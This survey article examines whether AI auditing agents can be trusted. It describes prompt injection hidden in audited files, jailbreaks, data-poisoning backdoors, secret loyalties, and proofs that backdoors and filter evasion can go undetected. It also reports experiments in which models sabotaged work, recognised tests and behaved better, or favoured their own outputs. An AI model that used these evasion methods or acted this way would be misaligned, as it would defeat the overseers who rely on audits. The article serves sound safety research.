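# Can AI auditors be trusted? Jailbreaks, prompt injection, backdoors and secret loyalties

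## What an AI auditing agent is and how it can be compromised

An AI auditing agent is an AI model that uses software tools to investigate an AI system or an organisation's records and report a verdict. It may question the system, search its training data, read source code or inspect the numbers inside the model. The model, code, data or company being audited is called the target. Developers have turned to such agents largely because human auditors are slow and few. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says a main reason it built agents to help audit its own models is that audits take a lot of researchers' time.

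Any auditor has to read what the audited party provides. This is unusually difficult for a language model because it receives both evidence and instructions as text. Someone could also have tampered with the model's training. Its verdict can therefore be wrong either because it missed something or because someone deliberately exploited a weakness such as susceptibility to jailbreaks or prompt injection, a backdoor, or a secret loyalty.

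### How an audit runs

An audit starts with a question and a set of tools. The agent gathers evidence, forms a hypothesis, tests it with its tools, and repeats these steps until it can report or runs out of turns.

When the target is a model, the auditor is usually looking for hidden behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have a hidden habit and to deny it when asked, then built an agent to find the habits. The agent can always set the target's background instructions and chat with it over many turns. Some of the extra tools need only black-box access, meaning access to the model's inputs and outputs. One of these tools writes the opening words of the target's reply and lets the target continue. Others need white-box access, which adds the model's weights and its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer.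 The agent keeps a research log and a separate list of candidate behaviours. At the end it cuts the list to ten at most, and a second language model checks whether any of them matches the planted habit. Allowing ten guesses is generous, because in a real audit nobody knows the answer in advance, and people would have a good deal of work to do to separate one true suspicion from nine false ones.

One target in the set gave only enthusiastic feedback to Anthropic's researchers but behaved normally with everyone else, so ordinary conversation revealed nothing odd. A tool then prompted the target to write messages that users might send, and some of these introduced the writer as an Anthropic researcher. The agent sent those messages to the target as if it were the user, compared the replies with those given to other users, and correctly identified the behaviour.

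The other main setting is the audit of private records or code on behalf of an outside party, to check what a company did, such as whether it trained on data it had promised to leave out or ran the safety tests it reported. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of the leading AI companies, depends on access to information those companies do not publish. An AI agent could read far more of it than a human team, possibly without any outside person seeing it, which is also why some people want AI auditors for treaties.

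The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models, has used a simple system similar to the records audit. CAISI had too many test transcripts for its staff to read, and *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how three language models check them for cheating. Each reviewer receives the transcript, a rubric with examples, and notes on the intended solution. For each kind of cheating it detects, it returns a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI pooled the scores and reported detections with an average confidence of at least 5. These reviewers are not really agents, because they only fill in a form and cannot look for more evidence. But like an auditing agent, they are exposed to text written by the model being evaluated.

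### An invented audit of training logs

Suppose a developer has promised a regulator that its training never rewards or penalises a model for what it writes in its chain of thought, the working text that comes before an answer. The concern is that a model graded on this text could learn to keep incriminating plans out of it. Such grading has happened by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses an OpenAI investigation into training runs whose automated graders had seen the chain of thought, and notes that a similar error at Anthropic exposed it in 8% of training episodes for three models. OpenAI found its cases by scanning past runs with an automated system. The rest of this example is invented.

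The regulator's agent gets read access to a year of training logs, configuration files and grading code. It also gets a chat channel to the developer's own AI assistant, which answers questions about the company's systems. The agent finds that most grading templates strip out the chain of thought, but one group of runs used an older template. It suspects that these runs passed the full text to the grader, so it pulls a sample of the exact inputs the grader received and finds the chain of thought there. It reports a breach and lists the runs. A named official then decides whether to sign the finding. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) would require this step. Its audit protocol lets AI systems supply hypotheses and evidence, but only a human with authority to withhold the audit opinion may issue it.

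Prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads as data, would enter this audit through the files. An engineer who wants the older runs to go unnoticed could leave a comment in their configuration files telling any AI reader that those runs fall outside the audit. A human auditor would find the comment suspicious, but a language model may skip the runs. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the problem to the technology itself, which "inherently does not distinguish" between instructions and data. The agency suggests treating the model as a confusable deputy, a system that an outsider can trick into using its legitimate powers for the outsider's benefit. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe the same weakness in a hypothetical purchasing audit, where a supplier's note suppresses a warning about the supplier's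 own invoice.

The chat channel is the more likely route for a jailbreak, which is input that makes a model abandon the rules or role that its training or instructions set. If asked about the old template, the developer's assistant might describe the whole audit as an exercise in which findings do not count. Plain argument may be enough. The blog post *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes an informal experiment in which an audited model, without being prompted to by a human, responded to criticism by asking the AI auditor to leave an unresolved weakness to follow-up testing. The auditor's final report changed to "compliant" in one in eight cases. Whether to call that a mild jailbreak or just a weak auditor is partly a matter of judgment. Jailbreaks also overlap with prompt injection, since a hidden instruction can carry a jailbreak. Usually, though, an injection is disguised as data, while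 a jailbreak can arrive openly in a message from the other side. Either attack only requires the developer to control something the agent will read, and an audited company always does.

Backdoors and secret loyalties are already in the agent's weights when the audit begins. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. Suppose somebody tampered with the training of the agent's model so that it reports no breach when the run labels follow a certain naming pattern. An engineer who knows the pattern uses it to label the older runs. Nothing in the files looks like an instruction, and the agent performs well on every test that lacks the pattern.

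Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe two main ways to plant such behaviour. An attacker can seed public web pages or code repositories with text that a developer will later collect for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. This requires no inside access, but the attacker cannot be sure that the text will survive filtering or have the intended effect. The attacker can instead tamper with the smaller datasets used later to shape the model's behaviour. That usually takes an insider, who can study the filters first and write examples that will pass them. Banerjee and Aarne also worry about a cruder attack, in which someone swaps the finished weights for a poisoned set. They recommend checksums and signed copies at each stage of development to guard against this.

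A secret loyalty is a planted, undisclosed disposition to advance the interests of a particular actor, known in the literature as the principal. If the agent's principal were the developer, the audit could go wrong without a trigger, through choices that would each look like an ordinary judgement call. The agent might find the old template and decide that a sample is unnecessary, read an ambiguous log field in the developer's favour, or write up the breach as a documentation error.

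*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* places such loyalties on two scales: how wide a range of situations activates them, and how freely the model chooses what to do for its principal. A loyalty with one fixed trigger and one fixed action is hard to tell apart from a backdoor. At the other extreme, the model looks for a chance to help its principal in every exchange and chooses its own means. Banerjee and Aarne attribute the difference more to the model's capability than to how the loyalty was planted, so the same poisoned data that gives today's model a simple bias might lead a stronger model to scheme. They judged that models at the time of writing could not yet scheme on an attacker's behalf. However, according to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, researchers can already train proof-of-concept versions of simpler loyalties into openly available models,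 and these versions evade black-box audits.

A developer who can rewrite the logs can mislead an auditing agent without any of these attacks, because even an uncompromised agent reaches the wrong verdict when its records are false. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that when an audit relies on ordinary provider logs, an operator with access to the host can alter them afterwards without detection.

### Flaws in the auditor and flaws in the target

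In the invented audit, the auditing agent had the backdoor and the loyalty. AuditBench instead puts hidden behaviours, including secret loyalties, in the target models and measures how well an agent finds them. Writers use the same words for both problems, so readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about the other. An agent could find every planted loyalty in a set of test models and still have one of its own, and an agent whose weights nobody has tampered with could still be a poor investigator.

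The remedies also differ. Better tools and deeper access help an agent find flaws in a target, but trust in the agent depends on who trained it, who could reach its training data and how it behaves on hostile input. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that an attacker inside the training pipeline could compromise the safety monitor along with the model, and advises governments to obtain evaluation tools independently of the systems under evaluation. The practitioners in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), a study of people working alongside auditing agents, had more everyday doubts about whether the agent that proposed test scenarios reflected current attack techniques and how reliable the agent that detected failures was. The study recommends keeping versions of the agents and their prompts and re-evaluating them at intervals. That should catch an agent that has become outdated,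 but probably not a backdoor whose trigger none of the tests contains.

The two problems combine when the auditor and target share components, such as a model family, training data, tools or hosting. Ghanem and Al-Bander expect that an injection that hijacks the target will tend to deceive an auditor from the same family. They apply the same reasoning to company records, and give their lowest grade for technical independence to a model that audits invoices drafted by its own family. If the auditor and target were built from the same base model, and that model was trained on poisoned text, the auditor would have the same flaw it was looking for.

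### Four ways an audit can fail

Information security classifies harms by whether they damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. Banerjee and Aarne apply this scheme to AI systems. According to the OECD's summary, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attackers' goals in nearly the same way, with privacy in place of confidentiality. An audit verdict can lose its integrity by becoming too lenient or too harsh, so an audit can fail in four ways.

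A false all-clear is a report that no breach happened when one did. Any of the four weaknesses can cause one, and so can ordinary incompetence. Sheshadri and colleagues saw agents use a productive tool only five to ten times before going back to plain conversation. Other agents saw the hidden behaviour but didn't recognise it as what they were looking for. Incomplete reading can also cause a false all-clear. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a provider of verification infrastructure whose instrument stopped at its size limit on 74 web addresses, so each record was authentic but covered only the start of the content. An agent that reads only the first part of a long training log can make the same mistake. Nobody can tell from a single report whether the agent missed a breach by accident or was made to miss it.

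An auditing agent can also make the opposite error and accuse a model falsely. It might see the chain of thought in a log and conclude that the grader saw it, when the software had only stored it. Some of the tools that Sheshadri and colleagues tested made targets look misaligned when they were not, and agents then followed false leads. A rival might want false accusations, and so might the developer, if enough of them would discredit the audits. Ghanem and Al-Bander want reports to give an auditor's false-flag rate beside its detection rate, because an auditor that flags everything would have a perfect detection rate.

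Sometimes the agent reaches no verdict, either because it uses up its budget on padded logs or because text in the files triggers its safety training and it refuses to continue. This may be enough for a company that wants delay. If the rules count an unfinished audit as a pass, the result is a false all-clear.

The last failure is a leak of training methods that the agent reads and the developer would never show a competitor. An injection could make the agent copy them into its report or send them out through a tool. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) proposes using a capable model as a trusted third party, provided that it keeps no memory of the private data and explicit controls govern what information may leave. If the agent may output only yes or no, very little can leak. But a compromised agent could still falsely answer "yes" as a prearranged signal about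 something else in the logs, and the leak would look like a false accusation.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theoretical results follow from stated assumptions, and some set limits that no auditor can get past while those assumptions hold. They do not establish how often the assumptions hold. Ghanem and Al-Bander, for instance, chose the parameters of their numerical study and say that its results are not evidence about any deployed agent. Because model organisms are models that researchers have deliberately given a known flaw, experiments with them allow an exact count of an auditor's hits and misses. Anthropic cautions that such artificial behaviours may not resemble those of real models. In adversarial tests, a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack is little evidence of security unless the attacker knew the defence and adjusted to it.

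Real cases show that someone has carried out a manipulation outside a laboratory, but not how often this happens, because the best-hidden manipulations are never discovered. A prototype shows that a design can run, usually among people who want it to. Institutional reviews show what informed outsiders conclude from the material a company lets them see. Redwood Research's reviewer found that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models, but said it would not persuade a reader who assumed the company had chosen what to report.

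## Theoretical results on detection, filtering and independent auditors

### Why a language model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

Websites used to suffer badly from SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form and the database runs it. Programmers largely solved this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so that the database can treat the user's text only as data. In the National Cyber Security Centre article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because they only predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far.

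A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers. The word "ignore" gets the same numbers whether a regulator wrote it in the auditing agent's instructions or an engineer wrote it in a configuration file. Developers add markers to show the source of each part of the prompt, but the markers are tokens too, and the model learns to respect them only through training. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined models' internal activations and found that models judge a passage's source mostly by how it sounds, even when its marker shows a different source.

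Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn the problem into an impossibility proof. They ask how well an ideal observer could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking at the model's internal representation of it. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce the same distribution of representations and 1 if the distributions never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, even the ideal observer gets one passage in a hundred wrong. For security this average is too kind, because an attacker can choose text that falls in the overlap. Pant and colleagues add that the model mixes untrusted text into the same computation that decides whether to refuse a request or use a tool, and that finite training cannot cover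 the endless ways of encoding one message. They conclude that no defence inside such a model can guarantee that re-encoding a message will never change those decisions.

The proof depends heavily on the overlap. The overlap is obvious for single tokens, but a model also uses context, and Pant and colleagues assume the overlap for representations in context without deriving it. Findings by Ye and colleagues suggest that this assumption is realistic for current models. But the theorem only rules out a perfect guarantee and doesn't give a rate at which attacks succeed. It also doesn't cover designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or that leave decisions about tools to ordinary software outside the model.

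*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and elsewhere, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. It proposes treating the model as untrusted and having outside software check every action. In an audit, this should help prevent leaks, since the software can block the agent from sending a file. It does less to protect the verdict, because the agent must be allowed to report that it found no breach, and the software would let that report through even if it were false.

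### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a firm hired to train a model can plant a backdoor that its client may have no practical way to detect. In the paper's example, a bank hires a firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by altering a few insignificant digits.

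Their definition of "undetectable" comes from cryptography. A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. Efficient means that the algorithm's running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. A somewhat larger computer would therefore not enable an auditor to detect the backdoor.

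For auditors with black-box access, who can only query the model, the theorem applies to any classifier, meaning any model that sorts inputs into categories. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid digital signature, which nobody can forge without the key. If secure signature schemes exist, these auditors cannot find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the clean version. Seeing some triggering inputs would not let them make new ones, and the backdoor can survive further training. The theorem does not rule out that someone who inspects the model's internals will notice the backdoor.

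The result for white-box access is stronger but covers far fewer models. The auditor can inspect the weights, the training code and all the training data. The attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient auditor can detect the resulting backdoor in two simple kinds of network, one that uses random Fourier features and one with a single hidden layer. The proofs assume that certain problems about lattices and about hidden patterns in random data are too hard for any efficient algorithm.

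An auditor who distrusts whoever trained a classifier therefore cannot rely on clean test results to rule out a backdoor. The same concern applies to tests of the auditing agent itself. But the theorems do not imply that any particular language model has a backdoor, or that backdoors are usually undetectable. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the white-box proof needs a single layer whose weights come from a known random distribution, and that nobody can write down such a distribution for a pre-trained model.

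A later construction, from 2024, covers a class of language models, but it relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a method of scrambling programs that is still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends white-box undetectability to networks with many layers. Its guarantee is statistical, so it would hold even against an auditor with unlimited computing power.

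The 2022 white-box attack requires control of the training randomness. An attacker who can only poison the training data has less power, at least when the backdoor enters solely through the labels, which tell the model how to respond to each example. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that anyone with the weights and as many labelled examples of triggering and ordinary inputs as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule that determines which inputs trigger such a backdoor. The model learned the rule from such examples during the attacker's training run, so a defender can repeat the run. For the same reason, an attacker cannot use labels to plant a rule that is too hard to learn. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, no version of the backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

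This would help an investigator who has collected triggering examples after an incident, but an auditor starting from nothing has none. Kaneko says explicitly that reconstructing a trigger rule is a different problem from detecting that a backdoor exists.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare methods that remove a backdoor without detecting it to handwashing, which people do without first checking for germs.

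Their introductory example is a program that adds whole numbers, wrapping round at some maximum, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results, which cancels out the u. The program almost never has to answer the original question, so an error on that pair does little harm. Each round needs three correct answers. Fewer than half the rounds go wrong, so a majority vote over many rounds is almost certainly right.

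Goldwasser and colleagues prove that related methods work for prediction tasks whose correct answers lie close to a linear or polynomial formula, or to a yes-or-no function that a few simple patterns dominate, such as a shallow decision tree. These methods need only black-box access and make no unverifiable assumptions about the suspect model, but they assume a lot about the task. The question of whether a company's grading software exposed a model's chain of thought does not fit those assumptions, and it is hard to see how an auditor could replace it with random questions whose answers combine into a verdict.

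Goldwasser and colleagues discuss other remedies in their 2022 paper. A client that already knows which training procedure it wants could supply the random numbers for training, or demand proof that the trainer drew them properly. The client could also add random noise to every input and combine the results, which can cancel the effect of the attacker's small changes. They warn that an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can prepare larger changes.

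### Filters and the models they guard

An auditor that cannot establish in advance that a model is safe might still monitor its inputs and outputs. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that monitoring also has limits. Their main theorem concerns a filter that must block harmful prompts and let ordinary ones through. The filter's designers may query the model, but the filter has no access to the model's weights and runs much faster than the model.

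The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are messages that are quick to lock but take a set amount of computing time to open, however many machines work on them in parallel. An attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the seemingly random word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. Only the model has enough computing time to open it. If time-lock puzzles exist, then for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are a model and a matching source of harmful prompts that together defeat every filter without enough time to open the puzzles.

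Ball and colleagues prove similar results for other arrangements:

| What the filter reads | What the constructed model does | Which filters fail | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Opens time-locked requests | Those much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Prompts | Shares a secret key with the attacker | All efficient ones | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
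| Prompts | Has a public key, which the attacker uses to encrypt requests | All efficient ones | Public-key encryption exists |
| Outputs | Hides harmful content in ordinary-looking answers | All efficient ones, even those that run longer than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |

A further theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts instead of just rejecting them.

Ball and colleagues designed these models to fail and describe them as contrived. In the output case, they also tailor the definition of harm so that an answer counts as harmful if it contains a hidden puzzle whose solution is harmful. The theorems do not show that any existing model behaves like this. To argue that contrived cases can still matter, Ball and colleagues cite the 2016 theft of over $60 million from Ethereum contracts through a flaw that had once looked like a theoretical edge case. Their conclusion that outside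 filters cannot make AI safe is reasonable if "safe" means guaranteed for every possible model, but it leaves open how many real harmful prompts a good filter would catch.

An auditing agent also has advantages over the filter in the main theorem, since it can spend longer on a log than the target spent producing it and may have access to the target's weights. Extra time doesn't help in the two cases that involve keys. This is a concern because a model that shares a secret with an outsider closely resembles one with a secret loyalty. White-box access might in principle help with such a model, since it has to store its key somewhere.

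Ball and colleagues raise two objections to the alternative of making the filter as capable as the model. Somebody would have to align the filter, and if they managed it, there would be little reason to keep using the untrusted model. The second objection is weaker for audits, because a regulator can't replace a company's model with its own, and checking a sample of a model's work takes much less effort than doing all of it.

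### The chance that auditor and target miss the same fault

A second check can catch a fault that one auditor misses, but its value depends on whether both checks miss the same things. Ghanem and Al-Bander model a target that should have caught a fault itself, such as an agent that checks invoices, and an auditor that checks again.

Let pA be the probability that the target misses the fault and pB the probability that the auditor does. Count a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. The covariance of the two results is the probability that both miss, minus pA·pB. Their correlation, ρ, is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which are √(pA(1−pA)) and √(pB(1−pB)). Rearranging gives

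P(both miss) = pA·pB + ρ·√(pA(1−pA)·pB(1−pB))

If the target and the auditor each miss 20% of faults and their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of all faults. A correlation of 0.5 between their misses adds 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08, which raises the share to 0.12. The auditor then overlooks three in five of the faults that the target missed, compared with one in five if their misses were independent.

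A related formula gives the effective number of auditors in a panel. If n auditors have the same miss rate p and each pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average result is p(1−p)/n multiplied by 1 + (n−1)ρ. Setting this equal to the variance for a panel of independent auditors gives an effective number of

n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

Nine auditors with a correlation of 0.5 count as 9/5 = 1.8 independent auditors, and no panel with that correlation can count as more than 2. This number measures how noisy the panel's average is, so it doesn't directly give the chance that every member misses a fault.

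For that, Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a model from the engineering of redundant safety systems. With probability γ, something the reviewers share, such as a blind spot in their common base model, makes all of them miss. Otherwise each misses independently with probability q. The chance that the target and k auditors from its family all miss is then

γ + (1−γ)·q^(k+1)

The paper gives the exponent as k, which is right only if the k reviewers include the target. Its formula for one target and one auditor has q², which fits an exponent of k + 1 if k counts only the auditors. Either way, the second term goes to zero as k grows, so the lower limit is γ.

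If γ = 0.1 and q = 0.1, each reviewer alone misses 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 of faults. With one same-family auditor, 0.109 of faults escape both it and the target. A second lowers this to 0.1009, but adding more never brings it below 0.1. A single fully independent auditor with the same miss rate lowers it to 0.19 × 0.19, or about 0.036. Even an independent auditor that missed half of all faults would let only 0.19 × 0.5 = 0.095 through, less than any number of same-family auditors would.

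Real auditors may not behave this way. In their numerical study, Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that each reviewer misses 10% of faults and that shared causes account for 90% of the misses of an auditor from the same family as the target. Under these assumptions, the same-family auditor catches only 9.9% of the faults the target missed, while an auditor from another vendor catches 50.9%. But they assumed the 90% figure rather than measuring it, and the 9.9% follows almost directly from it.

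The lower limit may be much less than γ, or zero, if faults range from easy to hard with no group that every reviewer is certain to miss. Reviewers would still tend to miss the same faults, but each extra reviewer would keep reducing the share that all of them miss. Ghanem and Al-Bander credit this objection to Taiko Toeda, who replicated their study. With the same 10% miss rate and the same correlation between pairs, nine reviewers all miss 4.64% of faults in the shared-cause model and 0.94% if difficulty varies continuously. Data on pairs cannot distinguish the two models, so an experiment would need panels of at least three. Ghanem and Al-Bander still expect some lower limit where every reviewer in a family shares a flaw, such as vulnerability to the same prompt injection.

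### Measured correlation between AI judges

The closest measurements come from language models that grade text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. At that correlation, nine judges are worth 2.18 independent ones, and a panel of any size is worth at most about 2.6.

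The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, barely above the best single model's 71.8%. Judges with the same individual error patterns but independent mistakes would have reached about 94%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of this gap. Kohli found that items on which the human annotators disagreed accounted for only 6.8% of the gap, or 13.5% with a finer breakdown.

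All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1%, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. This figure also gives a rough test of the two models of shared misses. Given the judges' average error rate of 0.325 and correlation of 0.391, the shared-cause model predicts about 16%, while the model with a continuous range of difficulty predicts about 4.7%, which is much closer. On this task, extra judges probably kept reducing the number of items that everyone got wrong, even though they barely improved the majority vote. An audit that followed up any single auditor's suspicion could therefore benefit from more auditors, but it would also make more false accusations.

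Classifying sentences is very different from investigating a company. Some of the shared errors may also reflect a convention about what counts as a contradiction more than a blind spot, since about half of the mistakes on the 51 items came from judges labeling something a contradiction when most people did not.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also reports strong correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions. Those figures are probably inflated, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome of each question is the same for all three models.

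*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), whose largest dataset covers 349 models, finds that two models more often agree on a wrong answer if they have the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size. This supports choosing an auditor from a different family. But accurate models also agree more on their errors, so the best auditors may make similar mistakes whoever develops them. Vendor names can also mislead, since one Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although there is no publicly stated link between them.

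An auditor could also be lenient towards models that share its ancestry. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), every tested judge of images and text favoured its own outputs, and nine of the 12 pairings of different Qwen models showed a preference within the family. A good model might rate its own answers highly because they are better, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work showing that simple comparisons can confuse quality with bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether judges simply favour text that is predictable to them. Some self-preference remained among highly predictable outputs, most clearly on a coding benchmark, and it was stronger when the judge recognised the output as its own.

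However, the leading models that graded answers for *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, were not strongly lenient towards models from their own families. There is better evidence that same-family auditors share mistakes than that they favour their own family.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that AI monitors failed to report a risky action more often when it appeared as their own earlier turn in a conversation than when a user presented it in a new one. Telling the monitor that the action came from the same model did not by itself produce this effect. A same-model auditor could therefore avoid the bias by starting a fresh conversation, but it would still have any blind spots it shares with the target.

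### Whether independent auditors exist

The 0.036 figure for a fully independent auditor assumes that reviewers with no shared components don't tend to miss the same things. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested a similar assumption about ordinary software, using 27 versions of a program written independently to one specification. The versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in 1985 that this can happen without shared code because some inputs are hard for everyone.

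Ghanem and Al-Bander accept the objection. They say that their model assumes zero correlation without shared components, and that replacing those components could remove at most the correlation the model attributes to them. The judge panel suggests that judges from different vendors are far from independent. Applying their model to Kohli's result, Ghanem and Al-Bander attribute up to about 46% of misses to shared causes, whereas an international safety standard expects roughly 0.5% to 5% for diverse programmable electronics. They therefore recommend adding a fixed program without machine learning for the most important checks. Such a program finds only what its author thought to look for, and its author may have misread the specification in the same way as whoever configured the target.

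## Experiments in which AI auditors search for planted hidden goals

An AI auditor's value depends first on how often it finds a flaw when nobody is attacking the auditor. Researchers measure this using model organisms, which are AI models with deliberately planted flaws. Most of these measurements come from Anthropic and its collaborators, who have an interest in the method working but have also published many of its failures.

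### The auditing game

The first auditors were people. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the automated graders that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this goal when asked. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of them found it. Those three could inspect the model's weights and search its training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with the model.

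Four teams are too few to show how much access matters. The winners also had two extra kinds of access, to the weights and to the data, so the result doesn't show how much each helped. The game is difficult to repeat with people because a team that has learned the answer cannot play again, and auditors differ in skill. An AI agent can start afresh any number of times, so researchers can change one tool and see whether the success rate changes.

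### Anthropic's three auditing agents

In July 2025 Anthropic presented three agents, each of which automates a different part of an audit.

The investigator agent played the game that Marks and colleagues had set for people. It could chat with the model, search the training data and use interpretability tools, which make a model's internal activations readable. In one run, these tools led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and a check confirmed it. Under realistic conditions, though, the agent solved the game in 13% of runs, largely because it fixated on its early hypotheses. Anthropic then ran many investigators in parallel and had an outer agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

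If runs succeeded or failed independently, four runs would give a 43% chance of at least one success. Anthropic's gain from "many" runs therefore looks modest. Either the agents tended to fail in the same way, or the outer agent did not always recognise a correct finding. The 42% may also be somewhat inflated, because Anthropic used the same game while developing the agent.

The evaluation agent starts from a description of a behaviour and builds a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Most failures involved subtle or rare behaviours. The agent is useful to someone who already suspects a particular behaviour, but it does not identify which behaviours to suspect.

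The red-teaming agent has the broadest task. It holds hundreds of conversations in parallel, looking for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many possibly concerning transcripts it produced. During the audit of Claude 4, it also found a behaviour that nobody had planted, the model's tendency to drift into what Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss" state.

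### Petri, and targets that recognise a test

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for broadly similar audits. A researcher writes seed instructions in ordinary language, for instance to test whether a model would blackmail someone to protect its goals. For each seed, an auditor model plans a scenario, writes the target model's background instructions, speaks as the user, and invents software tools and the results they return. If a line of questioning fails, the auditor can roll back the conversation and try another. A judge model then scores the transcript for traits such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), so researchers can read the worst cases first.

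Anthropic's pilot tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions. In some scenarios, the target model acted as an office agent and found evidence of wrongdoing in a company's files. Several models tried to report it to outsiders, some even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. The researchers discovered this only by varying the scenario, and would have missed it if they had relied on a score for whistleblowing.

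Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that the scores have no natural unit because they depend on how many seeds could plausibly bring out the behaviour, which is largely arbitrary. Petri can show that a model does something in at least one scenario, or does it more than another model on the same seeds, but it can't measure how often the model will do it in use.

Another difficulty is that many capable models recognise when they are being tested and behave better. To make tests harder to recognise, Petri 2.0 added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's moves and sends back implausible ones to be rewritten. Anthropic also revised the seed instructions, adding background detail and placing temptations later in the conversation, among duller material. Together, the two changes cut the rate at which Claude models recognised tests by a median of 47.3%. That figure covers only cases where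 the model wrote down its suspicion, and Anthropic had no firm evidence about suspicions that went unwritten.

Several targets also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative after the changes. The transcripts suggested that some had failed to notice the temptation because it was now less obvious. A more realistic audit can therefore make a model look safer for reasons unrelated to its character.

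The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute describes another attempt to make tests realistic, a test environment built on top of Petri that simulates a coding agent working inside an AI company. An add-on to the third version of Petri goes further and can run the test with the target's real background instructions and the real software around it. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It has now handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that other companies and governments will see the results as neutral.

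### Three saboteurs and two harmless models

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether Anthropic's audits would catch a model working against the company. They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless models for comparison. They did not train the saboteurs to hide what they did. Anthropic's internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds, and a researcher who normally judges models in the company's audits had two hours to judge these.

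He classified all five models correctly and gave each of the three saboteurs a more than 97% chance of being one. Working alone, the agent identified only one of the three, whether judged by its report or its average scores, although it had the evidence for the other two. One of them had written in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic, and the summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged such cases. But all five models, including the harmless ones, misbehaved erratically, and the incriminating transcripts were lost when the agent condensed thousands of transcripts into one report.

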